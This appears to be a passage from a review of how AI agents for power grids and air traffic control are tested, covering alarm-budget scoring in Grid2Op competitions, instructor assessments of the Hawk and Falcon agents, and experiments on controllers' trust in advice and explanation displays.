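BlueSky, an air traffic simulator that TU Delft began in 2013, contains models of aircraft performance and a worldwide database of airports and navigation points. Researchers can replace individual parts, such as the autopilot or conflict detection, and connect a controller's display. AI4REALNET uses it partly for dividing airspace into sectors. An agent's options in this task depend on the number of flights and available sectors, and a good division balances controllers' workload while keeping traffic safe and efficient. Any single score for the task has to weight each of those goals, as Flatland's score weights delays and collisions.

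Agents that succeed in a simulator are still some way from use in control rooms. *RL2Grid* (2025), a standard set of Grid2Op tasks for comparing learning methods, lists unsolved problems for reinforcement learning, including uncertain conditions, goals many steps ahead and physical limits that an agent must never break.

### Rationing and scoring alarms

An agent's average performance gives an operator little help in deciding when to take over. In 2021, RTE and its research partners ran a competition that also tested whether agents could warn of their own failures. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes its design and results. About 100 participants entered agents, which had to run part of a standard test grid through 24 simulated weeks. A program called the opponent disconnected one of ten lines about once a day, for two to eight hours,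 and chose heavily loaded lines more often.

The agent could raise an alarm for one of three areas of the grid whenever it had little confidence in its own actions. Without a limit, it could have raised one at every step and never missed a failure. The organisers therefore gave each agent an "attention budget" to represent a human operator's time and patience. Each alarm used 1 unit of the budget, which was capped at 3 units. The budget refilled at 1.5 units a day while the agent raised no alarms, so replacing the unit used by one alarm took 16 hours. An agent that used up its budget on three alarms in quick succession usually could not send another until the next day, even if the grid was about to collapse.

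An alarm counted only if it came between 60 and 10 minutes before the failure. Any later, the organisers reasoned, and an operator would have no time to study the problem; any earlier, and the warning would be too vague. They set the ideal at 35 minutes. For an agent that failed after a valid alarm, the alarm score was

100 × (1 − (d/25)²) × F,

where d is the number of minutes between the alarm and the ideal moment. F is 1 if the alarm named the right area and 0.67 if it did not. (The paper prints the formula without the square, but the scores it reports fit the squared version.) An alarm 20 minutes before a failure has d = 15, so it earns 64 points for the right area and about 43 for the wrong one. An agent that failed without a valid alarm got −200, and one that avoided failure got 100.

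The final score gave the alarms a weight of 30% and the cost of running the grid 70%. The cost score ran from −100 to 100, according to Marot (2022). The two best entries compare as follows:

| | Winner (Xd_silly) | Runner-up (SupremaciaChina) |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 57.45 | 47.63 |
| Operating-cost score | 59.80 | 54.69 |
| Alarm score | 51.94 | 31.17 |
| Weeks without a blackout | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
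| Failures with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |

Both agents blacked out the grid in a third of the weeks, and neither gave a usable warning much more than half the time. The individual scores imply that only one of their nine valid alarms named the right area, so an operator responding to the other eight would have looked first in the wrong part of the grid.

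The winner did better partly because it looked further ahead. A neural network predicted how actions would change the spare capacity on each line, and the agent searched for sequences of up to four actions, then simulated the best ones. It raised an alarm only when it found no sequence that would clear an overload. The runner-up chose one action at a time from a list of useful ones, using rules and simulation. It decided when to raise an alarm using rules about overloads and disconnected lines, and a learned model that estimated whether an alarm would be appropriate.

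In one simulated week in January, the runner-up sent its last alarm 75 minutes before it failed, which was too early to count, and had no budget left for another. The winner got through the same difficulty with four actions and failed only 19 steps before the end of the week. It had saved enough budget to send a valid alarm 20 minutes before failing. In two other weeks both agents timed their last alarms well, but Marot and colleagues attribute this partly to luck, because the agents had run out of budget at a convenient moment and would probably have sent more alarms if they could.

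Most of the missed warnings came only ten minutes before the collapse, often after the opponent had disconnected an important high-voltage line. An agent cannot predict a random disconnection, but it can work out in advance which disconnections it could not handle. The organisers tested this with two simple agents in 24 month-long scenarios, and both failed in every one. The first alarm rule looked for overloads only after a line was disconnected. Under this rule, an agent that took no action gave valid warnings of 14 of its 24 failures, and a more capable agent that simulated many actions gave valid warnings of 10. The organisers then changed the rule to simulate the loss of each vulnerable line beforehand. This raised the passive agent's total to 21, but the capable agent's only to 13.

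The better agent's failures were harder to predict because it solved the easy problems itself and failed for more complicated reasons. A rule that reacted to every overload also raised false alarms about problems the agent was about to fix. If this pattern holds for operational tools, improving an agent could make its remaining failures harder for an operator to foresee, which is close to what Bainbridge predicted for automation in general. The passive agent had the best alarm score but was useless at running the grid, so an alarm score can mislead when considered alone.

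No operator took part in the competition. An alarm used some of the budget but changed nothing else in the simulation, so the results cannot show whether a person would have understood the warning and prevented the blackout within 35 minutes. Marot and colleagues based the scoring on a popular formula in which trust grows with credibility, reliability and "intimacy", their term for how well an agent respects the operator's attention. They concluded that the agents were fairly reliable but too imprecise about the time and place of failures, and too careless with the budget, to be considered trustworthy yet.

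### Alerts, failure prediction and uncertainty

A 2023 competition changed the task so that an agent had to raise an alert if it might be unable to cope with the loss of a particular line within the next hour. This is closer to the N-1 rule that operators already follow, because it concerns the consequences of a possible fault instead of the exact time of a blackout. An ideal agent would send no alerts because it could handle any such loss, but a poor one should send many.

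*Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) describes the winning entry, from the French company Artelys. The runner-up had slightly better operating results (61.93 against 61.52) and made much better use of renewable energy (98.1 against 85.1), but Artelys came first because its alerts scored higher (61.13 against 48.97). Giving alerts slightly less weight could therefore have changed the winner. In a separate test on a more realistic simulator, the Artelys agent's score fell from 66.24 to 61.74, then recovered to 63.29 after some retraining. The loss is modest, although both simulators used a synthetic grid.

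Agents struggle to learn when to send an alert because they get very little feedback on most of their decisions to alert or stay silent. According to RTE's Grid2Op documentation, the reward for an alert usually arrives 12 steps (an hour of simulated time) later and is zero unless a line has failed or the grid has blacked out.

Another approach is to train a separate program to predict the agent's failures. Lehna and Hassouna (2024), in *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, sorted failures on Grid2Op into five common types and trained several models to recognise them in advance. The best model was 82% accurate, and it distinguished survival from failure in 87% of cases. These figures are promising, but to interpret them, control room operators would also need to know how many failures the model caught and how many of its warnings were false. If the grid survived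 in 87% of the test cases, for example, a program that always predicted survival would be just as accurate without ever giving a warning.

Researchers are also trying to measure the uncertainty of the predictions that agents use. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers AI4REALNET's work up to September 2025, mentions two techniques. An evidential network is a neural network that estimates how well its training data support a prediction, so its confidence should fall in unfamiliar conditions. Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put a range around its next forecast. Suppose 90% of earlier forecasts of a power line's load were within 6 percentage points of the actual load. If the model now forecasts 92% of the line's limit, engineers can show operators a range of 86% to 98%.

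That range should contain the true load about nine times in ten, but only if conditions resemble those in which engineers measured the errors. In an unprecedented storm, the range may be far too narrow, and operators who use it to decide when to check the tool would then be overconfident during such a storm. A useful test would measure how often the true load falls inside the range, separately for ordinary weather and for storms.

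### Learned agents that are easier to inspect

Learned agents for the grid usually contain several parts, some of which engineers can examine more easily than others. Artelys' winning entry used rules to decide whether to intervene, a neural network to choose switching actions, and an optimiser to adjust the output of power stations when switching was not enough. To build the network, its developers first simulated many of the roughly 75,000 possible switching actions and kept those that worked consistently. They then used a greedy program to choose the best of these in many situations, trained the network to imitate its choices, and finally improved the network by reinforcement learning. An engineer can read the list of permitted actions to see what the network might do, but cannot easily see why it picks one action over another.

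AI4REALNET also uses imitation learning to try to make learned agents more transparent. In ordinary imitation learning, the training data mark one action as correct in each situation, even if others would have worked nearly as well. "Soft labels" give partial credit to each good action, so the trained agent produces something like a ranking. CORDIS reports that such an agent performed better than agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, and credits it with ensuring explainability and safety. A ranking gives an operator alternatives to compare, which suits Miller's idea of evaluative AI. However, it does not explain the order, and only separate tests can establish that the actions are safe.

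The project has also combined reinforcement learning with decision trees. A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a line is above 95% of its limit, and an operator can follow all of them if the tree is small. Another of the project's tools lets operators ask "what if" questions and see the predicted result. *AINETUS*, a February 2026 presentation by Bessa, describes a plan to combine such agents with failure prediction, uncertainty estimates, an explanation dashboard and an operator's screen in one open-source package.

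### Sixty-two indicators

AI4REALNET's partners have written one test protocol for all three networks, with 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* lists the protocol's three subjects as technical performance at increasing scale, robustness and safety, and the balance between AI and human. Special programs simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures, much like the opponent in the 2021 competition, and some indicators measure how well an agent recovers afterwards. Others cover workload, trust and user experience, which requires people to work with the agent through the operator's screen. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* divides the evaluation into two validation campaigns.

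Unlike a single total, a long list of indicators does not let good punctuality hide a collision. But somebody then has to decide which of the 62 results an agent must achieve before it can advise an operator, and how much of a shortfall in one is tolerable, whereas the total made that decision automatically. Engineers can calculate recovery time after a fault from a log, but not whether a solution was good professional practice. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and the British air traffic control company NATS, asked instructors to judge that.

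### A trainee controller's assessment for software

Project Bluebird has built a digital twin of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages. A digital twin is a detailed simulation that uses data from the real system, in this case records of more than 20 million flights (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026, *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*). As in reality, two aircraft of the same type can climb and descend differently in the twin because of differences in weight, weather and airline procedure. An agent can issue the usual instructions, such as a new heading, level or speed, and a simulated pilot carries them out after a realistic delay.

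The twin calculates many scores automatically, including the number of times aircraft come too close to each other, fuel use and the number of instructions. Pepper and colleagues argue that these scores do not fully capture whether an agent's intentions suit the situation, so they also let controllers watch, question and interrupt the agent. For a formal test, they used the course that NATS gives its trainees.

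Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, adapt a course for trainee controllers to AI agents and call their version Machine Basic Training. The original course lasts five months and follows requirements set by the UK regulator. Trainees practise about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, then take an assessment on exercises they have not seen. Over a year of workshops, controllers and instructors selected the parts that software could reasonably attempt. They kept safety, controlling technique, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors, and left out radio communication and human factors such as resilience after mistakes. They fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance, so the agents had to meet them but not negotiate them. An agent's pass would therefore cover less than a trainee's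 pass, which is itself only an early step towards a licence.

Two prototype agents, Hawk and Falcon, took the assessment. Neither was trained by machine learning. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts and studying training material. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another is meant to shorten their routes and bring them to their cruising levels sooner. Falcon is an optimiser that represents each flight as a series of points and heights. It repeatedly varies these and keeps the better versions, in search of plans that are safe and efficient and that end where the next sector's controllers expect the aircraft.

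Each agent controlled three thirty-minute exercises while an instructor watched. The instructor graded each competency on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved" and wrote a report to justify the grades. A separate certified assessor then considered the three reports together. The assessment has no numerical pass mark, but a candidate must be satisfactory in every competency. A small isolated error need not lead to failure, though a repeated error or a flaw in technique may. Both agents first took the assessment in January 2025, and a revised version of Hawk took it again in August.

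| Agent and round | Graded satisfactory | Graded unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four competencies |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Falcon passed coordination because its developers required every plan to include the correct exit from the sector. It did less well on controlling because it looked for highly efficient paths instead of using the orderly, repeatable techniques that instructors teach. Hawk, whose rules came from experts, used more recognisable techniques.

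The assessor's written comments helped Hawk's developers more than the grades could have. In January the assessor noted that three aircraft had missed their agreed exit levels and that Hawk's plans were too short-term. The developers changed Hawk to detect conflicts earlier, move aircraft into position sooner and give more priority to exit levels. In August every aircraft left at its agreed level. Hawk clearly improved on these exercises, but three half-hour runs are a small sample, and the developers had tuned Hawk in response to the same kind of test.

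Expert grades are useful only if experts agree. Carvell and colleagues replayed 19 half-hour scenarios, some controlled by agents and some by human trainees, and at least seven instructors graded each one independently. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, and Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.64. Randomly shuffling the grades many times never produced values close to these. Instructors were about as consistent in grading agents as in grading trainees. Carvell and colleagues call this strong agreement, but with values around 0.6, two instructors can still differ over a particular run, which is a good reason to have a separate assessor read all the reports.

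A simulator that moved aircraft differently from the college's could also have distorted the results by creating or removing conflicts. To check for this, the researchers replayed trainees' instructions and compared the aircraft's positions in the two simulators. The average horizontal error was about a quarter of a nautical mile or less in all three assessments. Up to 8% of the aircraft in an assessment strayed beyond the limits instructors had suggested, and the researchers checked those aircraft by hand.

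### Separation kept but not ensured

The assessor's comments record no loss of separation by either agent; aircraft always stayed at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A count of violations would have given both agents a perfect safety record, but the instructors graded both unsatisfactory. Falcon's report mentions several situations in which safety "was not ensured", and Hawk's mentions one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation.

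Trainee controllers learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instructions follow and events do not go as expected. Suppose an aircraft at 30,000 feet needs to climb to 34,000, and its path crosses that of another at 32,000. The two will come within 5 miles of each other in two minutes. If the first aircraft climbs at 2,000 feet a minute, it will be 1,000 feet above the other in 90 seconds, with half a minute to spare. An agent that relies on this prediction clears it straight to 34,000 feet. But if the aircraft is heavy and climbs at only 1,000 feet a minute, it will be level with the other when they come within 5 miles. A careful controller first clears it to 31,000 feet, which keeps it at least 1,000 feet below the other aircraft however fast it climbs, and lets it continue once the paths have crossed.

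When the simulated aircraft climbs at the expected rate, neither instruction leads to a violation, and the log does not show that one of them depended on luck. Instructors notice the difference because they judge an instruction by what could have happened.

Their standard is also more informative in a short test. Each agent controlled traffic for 90 minutes per round. An agent that caused a loss of separation at random once an hour on average would be dangerously bad, yet it would have about a 22% chance of completing a round without one, so a clean round proves very little. Failures to ensure separation are much more common than actual losses, so they can reveal a weakness long before it causes a loss of separation.

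Pepper and colleagues describe the revised Hawk as close to passing, since it was satisfactory in three of four competencies. This is generous, because the fourth is safety, which the course treats as the core of the job. Safety may also be the hardest to fix. Hawk's developers could correct missed exit levels by changing a priority, but to ensure separation, the agent must consider many ways each instruction could go wrong.

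Computers can do some of that work once experts have identified the standard. The digital twin's automatic scores already include indicators of assured safety. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a later rule-based agent, Mallard. Before acting on a plan, Mallard simulates it under different winds and with slow pilot responses, and checks what would happen if radio contact failed for 15 minutes. It rejects any plan that does not keep aircraft apart in all of these cases. Early tests covered simplified scenarios in airspace with fixed parallel lanes. Controllers who walked through Mallard's plans found them similar to their own reasoning. Mallard can check only the variations its designers thought to simulate, so instructors would still need to look for others.

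The results for Hawk and Falcon do not apply directly to learned agents. Project Bluebird has also developed agents that use reinforcement learning, and these may have other faults. Kent and colleagues point out that such agents often make a rapid series of tiny changes to heading or speed, which a controller could not sensibly read out to a pilot. An instructor would notice these changes at once, but they might improve a score based only on separation and fuel. One recent technique combines the small changes into a single instruction.

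### Controllers watch the agents' reasoning

Instructors in Machine Basic Training judged what the agents did. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, by Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), controllers could also see some of the information behind each decision. They thought aloud as they watched Hawk and Falcon run a simulated sector. The researchers chose two displays after discussions with controllers. For any selected aircraft, coloured circles marked the "relevant" aircraft, those that limited what the agent could safely do with the selected one. Falcon's display also showed its planned paths. Hawk does not plan beyond its next instruction, so controllers had to infer its intentions from a list of its recent instructions.

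The circles exposed mistakes that controllers would not have seen from the traffic alone. Hawk marked one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers pointed out that this was too cautious, because the difference in speed was only 12 knots. At that rate the gap closes by one mile every five minutes, so two aircraft 10 miles apart would take 25 minutes to reach the 5-mile limit. In another case, the controllers could see no reason why Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that should have returned to its own route.

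Falcon's plans gave controllers more information but took more effort to understand. Falcon plans for many aircraft together, and an aircraft can be relevant because it affects a second one that in turn affects the first. One controller valued seeing what Falcon intended to do but said that "it is a lot to interpret". Hawk's display was easier to follow, largely because Hawk is simpler. A controller in a live sector may have only seconds to approve an instruction, so a complete plan could be too much to check, even though it contains more of what the controller needs to know.

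Seeing an agent's reasoning sometimes made controllers trust it less. One described growing more negative as an agent repeatedly failed to make an early plan for a pair of aircraft. Without the display, a safe outcome might have hidden this weakness. Lee and See's theory predicts that information about how a system works should lower trust if the system works badly. Given Hawk and Falcon's safety grades, a display that raised trust in them would have been a cause for concern.

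The controllers' lower trust may not always have been warranted. They judged the agents by their own standards of good controlling, and Procter and colleagues conclude that a transparent and safe agent can still fail to earn trust if it falls short of those standards. Some of the standards, such as the habit of ensuring separation, protect safety. Others may be matters of style, and an optimiser could find an unfamiliar solution that is just as safe and uses less fuel. Two of the researchers had already carried out an ethnography of UK controllers, and they expect that shared professional methods will have to change if agents join the work.

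These findings are preliminary because Procter and colleagues report controllers' comments, without trust scores or a comparison with sessions without the displays. Their study supports the claim that the displays helped controllers find faults, but cannot show how much trust changed or whether it came to match the agents' reliability. The controllers were also observers, so they did not have to accept or reject instructions while responsible for the traffic. The MAHALO experiment did ask controllers to respond to advice, and varied how closely it matched their own solutions.

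## Controlled experiments with air traffic controllers

MAHALO built on an earlier European project, MUFASA, which tested whether controllers are more willing to follow advice that matches their own way of working. Software designers had tried before to imitate controllers, but could never be sure that a particular controller would have chosen the program's solution. The MUFASA researchers avoided this problem by recording each controller's solutions and replaying them later as if a machine had produced them.

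### MUFASA's replayed solutions

Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland, three of them trainees, first worked by hand through two-minute scenarios, each with one planned conflict between two aircraft. About three weeks later they handled the same traffic again with an "automated" adviser that proposed a new heading or speed for one aircraft. They had 15 seconds to accept or reject each proposal. According to *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), half of the advice repeated the controller's own solution from the first session. The other half came from a colleague who had solved the same conflict differently, for example by slowing one aircraft instead of turning the other. The researchers rotated the map and renamed the entry and exit points to disguise the repetition. Controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

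Controllers accepted 75.0% of the advice that repeated their own solutions and 56.6% of the advice based on colleagues' solutions. They also responded about a second faster when the advice matched their own solution (4.9 seconds against 5.9). Traffic had almost as large an effect on acceptance, with controllers accepting 74.6% of the advice in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. Westin suggests that they may not have assessed the advice fully under time pressure. If so, some of the extra acceptance in busy traffic was a form of automation bias.

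All the advice, including the solutions from colleagues, was safe and workable, and the researchers told controllers that it would always solve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way. The gap of 18 percentage points therefore measures preference, not whether controllers would have spotted a bad solution. Westin recognises that a tool that copied a controller's bad habits might win acceptance in the same way.

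MUFASA also compared two rules for advice that a controller left unanswered. Under one rule the advice lapsed after 15 seconds, and under the other the system carried it out. The rule made no difference, but controllers nearly always answered in time, so the rules seldom took effect. The result is therefore weak evidence of how people behave when a system acts unless they object.

### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

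Controllers rejected 64 of the 256 pieces of advice that repeated their own solutions. (TU Delft's project page, *MUFASA 2*, gives 61 rejections.) They might have disliked taking advice from a machine, or from anyone, or they might have come to prefer a different solution in the weeks after giving their own. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) tested these possibilities with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees.

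All 14 controllers solved the same right-angle conflict four times by hand. Eleven were consistent about whether the aircraft they turned passed in front of the other or behind it, but only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. Controllers seem to have stable general habits but vary the details. An exact replay of a controller's earlier turn could therefore look wrong to that same controller. This variation could explain the rejections in MUFASA, although the follow-up did not prove it.

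To test for prejudice against machines, the researchers told the five experienced controllers in some runs that the advice came from another controller, and in others that it came from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice, too many for acceptance rates to reveal a difference between the two supposed sources. In questionnaires, they rated the supposedly human advice as safer and more like their own, although the solutions were the same. The acceptance rate also overstated agreement, since two participants admitted to accepting advice they disagreed with. One commented that there had been "no reason to distrust" it.

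The nine trainees tried two displays, one of which showed in more detail how each nearby aircraft limited the available headings and speeds. They found the advice easier to understand with the more detailed display, but the display did not change how often they accepted the advice. They accepted 14 of the 18 solutions that matched their own style and 12 of the 18 that did not. This difference is in the same direction as the Shannon result, but it is only two decisions and could easily be due to chance.

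Westin and colleagues proposed using conformance to introduce new tools. A tool could start by imitating each controller, then move gradually towards better solutions as trust grows. This might make the first months easier, but controllers would need to know that the tool was changing. Their early trust would be based on how closely its solutions matched their own, which is poor evidence about the unfamiliar solutions it offers later.

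### Three kinds of advice, three levels of transparency

MAHALO replaced the replays with advice from several models and varied how much explanation the display included. The fullest account, *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues, 2022), reports 34 controllers. Excluding two with faulty data left 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) give slightly different totals, 36 in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* and 35 in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*.

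Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, in six scenarios repeated six times each. Four to six weeks later, they supervised software that handled the routine traffic and advised them on one conflict per run. The advice was always to change one aircraft's heading, and it came from one of three sources.

Personal advice followed the controller's own habits. The researchers had hoped to train a separate machine-learning model for each controller, but they had too few recordings for the models to learn reliably. Instead, they looked for patterns in how each controller had solved each conflict and based the advice on those.

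A neural network trained on many controllers' solutions generated the group advice. It took a picture of the conflict and chose one of 16 categories of turn, such as 11 to 15 degrees to the right. The Italian version was trained on 720 recorded solutions and the Swedish version on 1,296, including the Italian ones.

"Optimal" advice came from a formula in which aircraft repel one another and the destination attracts them, and it used no recordings. A reinforcement learning agent adjusted how much distance the formula aimed for and how early it acted, to keep aircraft apart with the smallest detour.

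The display had three levels of transparency. The lowest showed only a line along the advised heading. The middle level added a diagram around the aircraft, with red zones for headings and speeds that would cause a conflict. The highest added a short text explaining the solution and giving the minimum distance there would be between the aircraft. Each controller worked through all nine combinations of advice and display in two different conflicts, making 18 runs. Controllers in Italy could accept the advice or modify it, with a small heading change or something more drastic such as a climb. Controllers in Sweden could also reject it and move the other aircraft.

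### What changed controllers' responses

The kind of advice clearly affected how much controllers agreed with it, but no kind had the highest agreement in every case. The table shows which kind controllers agreed with most, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Country and conflict | Closest distance the optimal advice aimed for | Advice with higher agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, first conflict | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimal, over personal and group |
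| Italy, second conflict | 7.7 nautical miles | No significant overall difference |
| Sweden, first conflict | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and optimal, over group |
| Sweden, second conflict | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group, over optimal |

Controllers' changes to the advice followed a similar pattern. In the first Italian conflict, they altered the planned distance between the aircraft by an average of 0.54 miles for optimal advice, 1.52 for group advice and 1.62 for personal advice. The order reversed in the first Swedish conflict, with 0.70 miles for personal advice, 1.45 for group advice and 2.02 for optimal advice. Swedish controllers also responded faster to personal advice than to group advice in that conflict.

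Personal advice did surprisingly badly in Italy. In the first conflict, the Italian controllers even rated the optimal advice as more like their own solution than the advice derived from their own recordings. The personal models had apparently left out something that mattered to the controllers. Each model was based on only six examples of a conflict, and most controllers had varied the aircraft, the direction of the turn or the final distance. MAHALO is therefore a weaker test of conformance than MUFASA, in which half the advice repeated the controller's earlier solution.

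The two countries' results are also hard to compare because the optimal advice differed. In Italy it came about 20 seconds into the scenario and proposed a turn of around 15 degrees. In Sweden it came after more than a minute and a half and left a much wider gap between the aircraft. Swedish controllers who disliked it in the second conflict may have found it late and wasteful, and Italian controllers might have felt the same if they had received that advice.

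Transparency had no significant overall effect on any measure. Where responses shifted, they tended to become less favourable as the display gave more explanation. Westin and colleagues examined whether the distance each controller had preferred to keep between aircraft in the first session could explain this. They split the controllers at each site into two equal groups by how close their preferred distance was to the one in the optimal advice.

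As transparency increased, the closer group's view of the optimal advice stayed the same or improved, while the other group's generally worsened. In the second Italian conflict, with the full explanation, the typical controller in the closer group did not change the planned distance, while the typical controller in the other group changed it by 2.57 miles. For example, a controller who likes to keep aircraft 10 miles apart may accept a proposed turn that leaves 6.6 miles if the display shows only a line, but will easily see the disagreement once the text states the distance.

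This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the data, and each group had only nine people in Italy and seven in Sweden. Seven measures, three displays and four conflicts give 84 possible comparisons between the groups. About four of these would look significant by chance, and the researchers report 11. In ten of the 11, the group with closer preferences responded more favourably, which is more consistent than chance alone would suggest. The exception was in the first Italian conflict, where the group with more distant preferences agreed more with the optimal advice when using the display that gave the least explanation.

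### Why explaining poor advice should lower acceptance

The MAHALO team had expected more transparency to increase acceptance, but the project summary on CORDIS describes a thought experiment that undermines this assumption. If a tool gives poor advice and the display makes its reasoning clear, controllers should accept less of the advice, as Lee and See's theory of trust also implies. The effect of a good explanation on average acceptance therefore depends on how much of the advice is good.

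An explanation that helps controllers tell good advice from bad can raise or lower their total acceptance of a tool's advice, depending on how much of the advice is good. Suppose an explanation raises acceptance of good advice from 80% to 90% and lowers acceptance of bad advice from 40% to 10%. Total acceptance then rises from 76% to 82% if nine in ten pieces of advice are good, but falls from 60% to 50% if only half are. A researcher who looked only at total acceptance would call the explanation a success in the first case and a failure in the second, although it is equally useful in both.

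MAHALO could not measure this benefit because it did not include plainly bad advice. All the optimal advice aimed for more than the required 5 miles of separation. Controllers who changed it after seeing the distance were enforcing a preference, sometimes for less separation, as when both groups reduced the gap in the second Swedish conflict. Westin and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as optimal partly depends on the user, and conclude that transparency should aim at understanding. That goal is sensible, but understanding also needs to be tested, because a controller who can say why the tool chose a turn may still fail to notice that it has overlooked a third aircraft.

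The displays that Procter and colleagues tested with Hawk and Falcon made some controllers more critical, apparently with good reason. An experiment could show whether explanations help controllers tell sound advice from faulty advice by mixing the two and comparing how often controllers accept each with and without an explanation.

Cocchioni and colleagues draw a different lesson from MAHALO and a related project, ARTIMATION. They argue that advice helps most when it closely matches the controller's own approach and comes with little explanation, and that transparency is not necessarily required as long as the system is effective. But a controller often needs transparency to find out whether the system is effective in a particular case. Their more specific recommendations are easier to defend. They would offer fuller explanations mainly in planning and other work with time to spare, and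 whenever the system's solution differs from the controller's. In an urgent conflict, they suggest, the controller may need to see only the resulting distance between the aircraft.

MAHALO's advice always moved one aircraft, whereas some controllers prefer to turn both slightly. Such advice can therefore steer people towards one style of solution even when they are free to refuse it. Comparing each proposal with their own plan can also add to controllers' work, a problem Bainbridge had noted with an earlier computer aid.

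### ARTIMATION's heatmaps

ARTIMATION tested whether pictures could explain advice quickly enough for controllers to use. Its software generated many possible sets of flight paths, kept and varied the better ones, and repeated the process. It scored each set on the length of any conflicts, the length of the routes and the number of instructions a controller would have to give. *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways of presenting the result, first shown to nine controllers. The "black box" display showed only the chosen paths, the instructions and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The heatmap added the alternatives the software explored, with safe areas in green and dangerous ones in red. A third display showed the solution as a sequence of pictures, sometimes with a less efficient alternative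 or the last moment at which a controller could act.

The heatmap lets a controller check some alternatives. If a plan turns an aircraft right, for example, the controller can see whether a left turn would enter a red area and how long they can delay the turn.

*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) later compared the heatmap with the black box in a test with 21 people recruited at the French civil aviation school ENAC. Ten were students close to finishing their training. The 11 "experts" were seven instructors and four former controllers who now worked in research or training. Each person completed one practice scenario and one measured scenario with each display.

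The researchers estimated workload from the ratio of slow brain waves at the front of the head to faster waves further back. This ratio was lower with the heatmap, for experts and students alike (p = 0.034). Most of the total variation came from differences between people, and the display accounted for less than 2%. Participants also reported greater willingness to use the tool with the heatmap (p = 0.048), but this result is so close to the usual threshold of 0.05 that a few different answers could have made it non-significant. The heatmap made no difference to how much they thought the tool would improve their work.

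A second brain measure, which the researchers call acceptance, favoured the heatmap, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.070). It compares activity on the right and left sides of the front of the brain, on the theory that the balance reflects a tendency to approach or withdraw from something. This fits neither of the usual meanings of acceptance, so the result cannot be compared with the 75% in MUFASA, which counted decisions.

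In interviews, students generally liked the heatmap, while experts ended up preferring the black box because it was simple and resembled tools they already knew. The experts feared that coloured areas would clutter the radar screen and hide important information, and they thought the heatmap more useful for training and planning. Yet they also wanted more explainability before they would trust the tool. The questionnaires showed no significant difference between experts and students in how the heatmap affected willingness to use the tool, but the groups were so small that a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

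Cartocci and colleagues did not deliberately include faulty solutions, so their results concern how the display felt to use. In interviews, some participants, especially students, said they began to doubt their own solution when the software's was different. This is worth testing properly, because such doubt can help a trainee learn if the software is right but can lead them to abandon a sound plan if it is wrong.

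### Systems that take over aircraft

In the experiments on advice, the controller could respond to each proposal. Other European projects have tested software that takes over some of the traffic. The German Aerospace Center, DLR, developed one such system because Europe lacks about 700 controllers. A sector normally has two controllers, one who instructs the aircraft and one who plans and coordinates. Böhm, Meier and colleagues describe in *Design and positioning of an HMI for cooperative working* how DLR first gave a single controller a set of support tools. In simulations, one person could then handle up to 80% of the sector's declared capacity, but the number of tools added to the workload. DLR therefore created a "digital controller", DIRC, which instructs some aircraft directly and leaves the rest to the human.

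In DLR's LOKI project, a human and DIRC together managed up to 25% more traffic than the sector's present maximum, according to DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026). DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* adds that the European controllers who took part handled this traffic safely and efficiently.

That figure is large, but it compares simulated traffic with an official limit, not DIRC with another way of staffing the sector. Such limits normally leave some margin, and two human controllers might also exceed this one for the length of an exercise. Measuring what DIRC contributes would require giving the same traffic to a human pair, a person with DIRC and a person with ordinary tools. In its announcement, DLR does not mention such a comparison or give the number of participants or the number of mistakes by either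 partner. "Up to" also means that the figure is the best case, and an average would be more informative.

Supervision is the main open question. Suppose a sector's limit is 40 flights an hour, so 125% of the limit is 50. If DIRC takes 25 of them, the human instructs fewer aircraft than before but must understand what the other 25 are doing, in case DIRC hands one back.

In a small test of DIRC's interface, Böhm and colleagues showed four controllers and six other air traffic experts a still image of a traffic situation. A sound then called their attention to a second display, where they dealt with a request from the digital controller. When they looked back, something in the first image had changed. They noticed 88% to 100% of the changes after a request about a conflict, depending on the design of the second display, but only 44% to 63% after an emergency. The results show that a request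 from a digital partner can take attention away from the traffic. The figures are not error rates for the job, because the changes differed between scenarios and a still image is a poor substitute for live radar.

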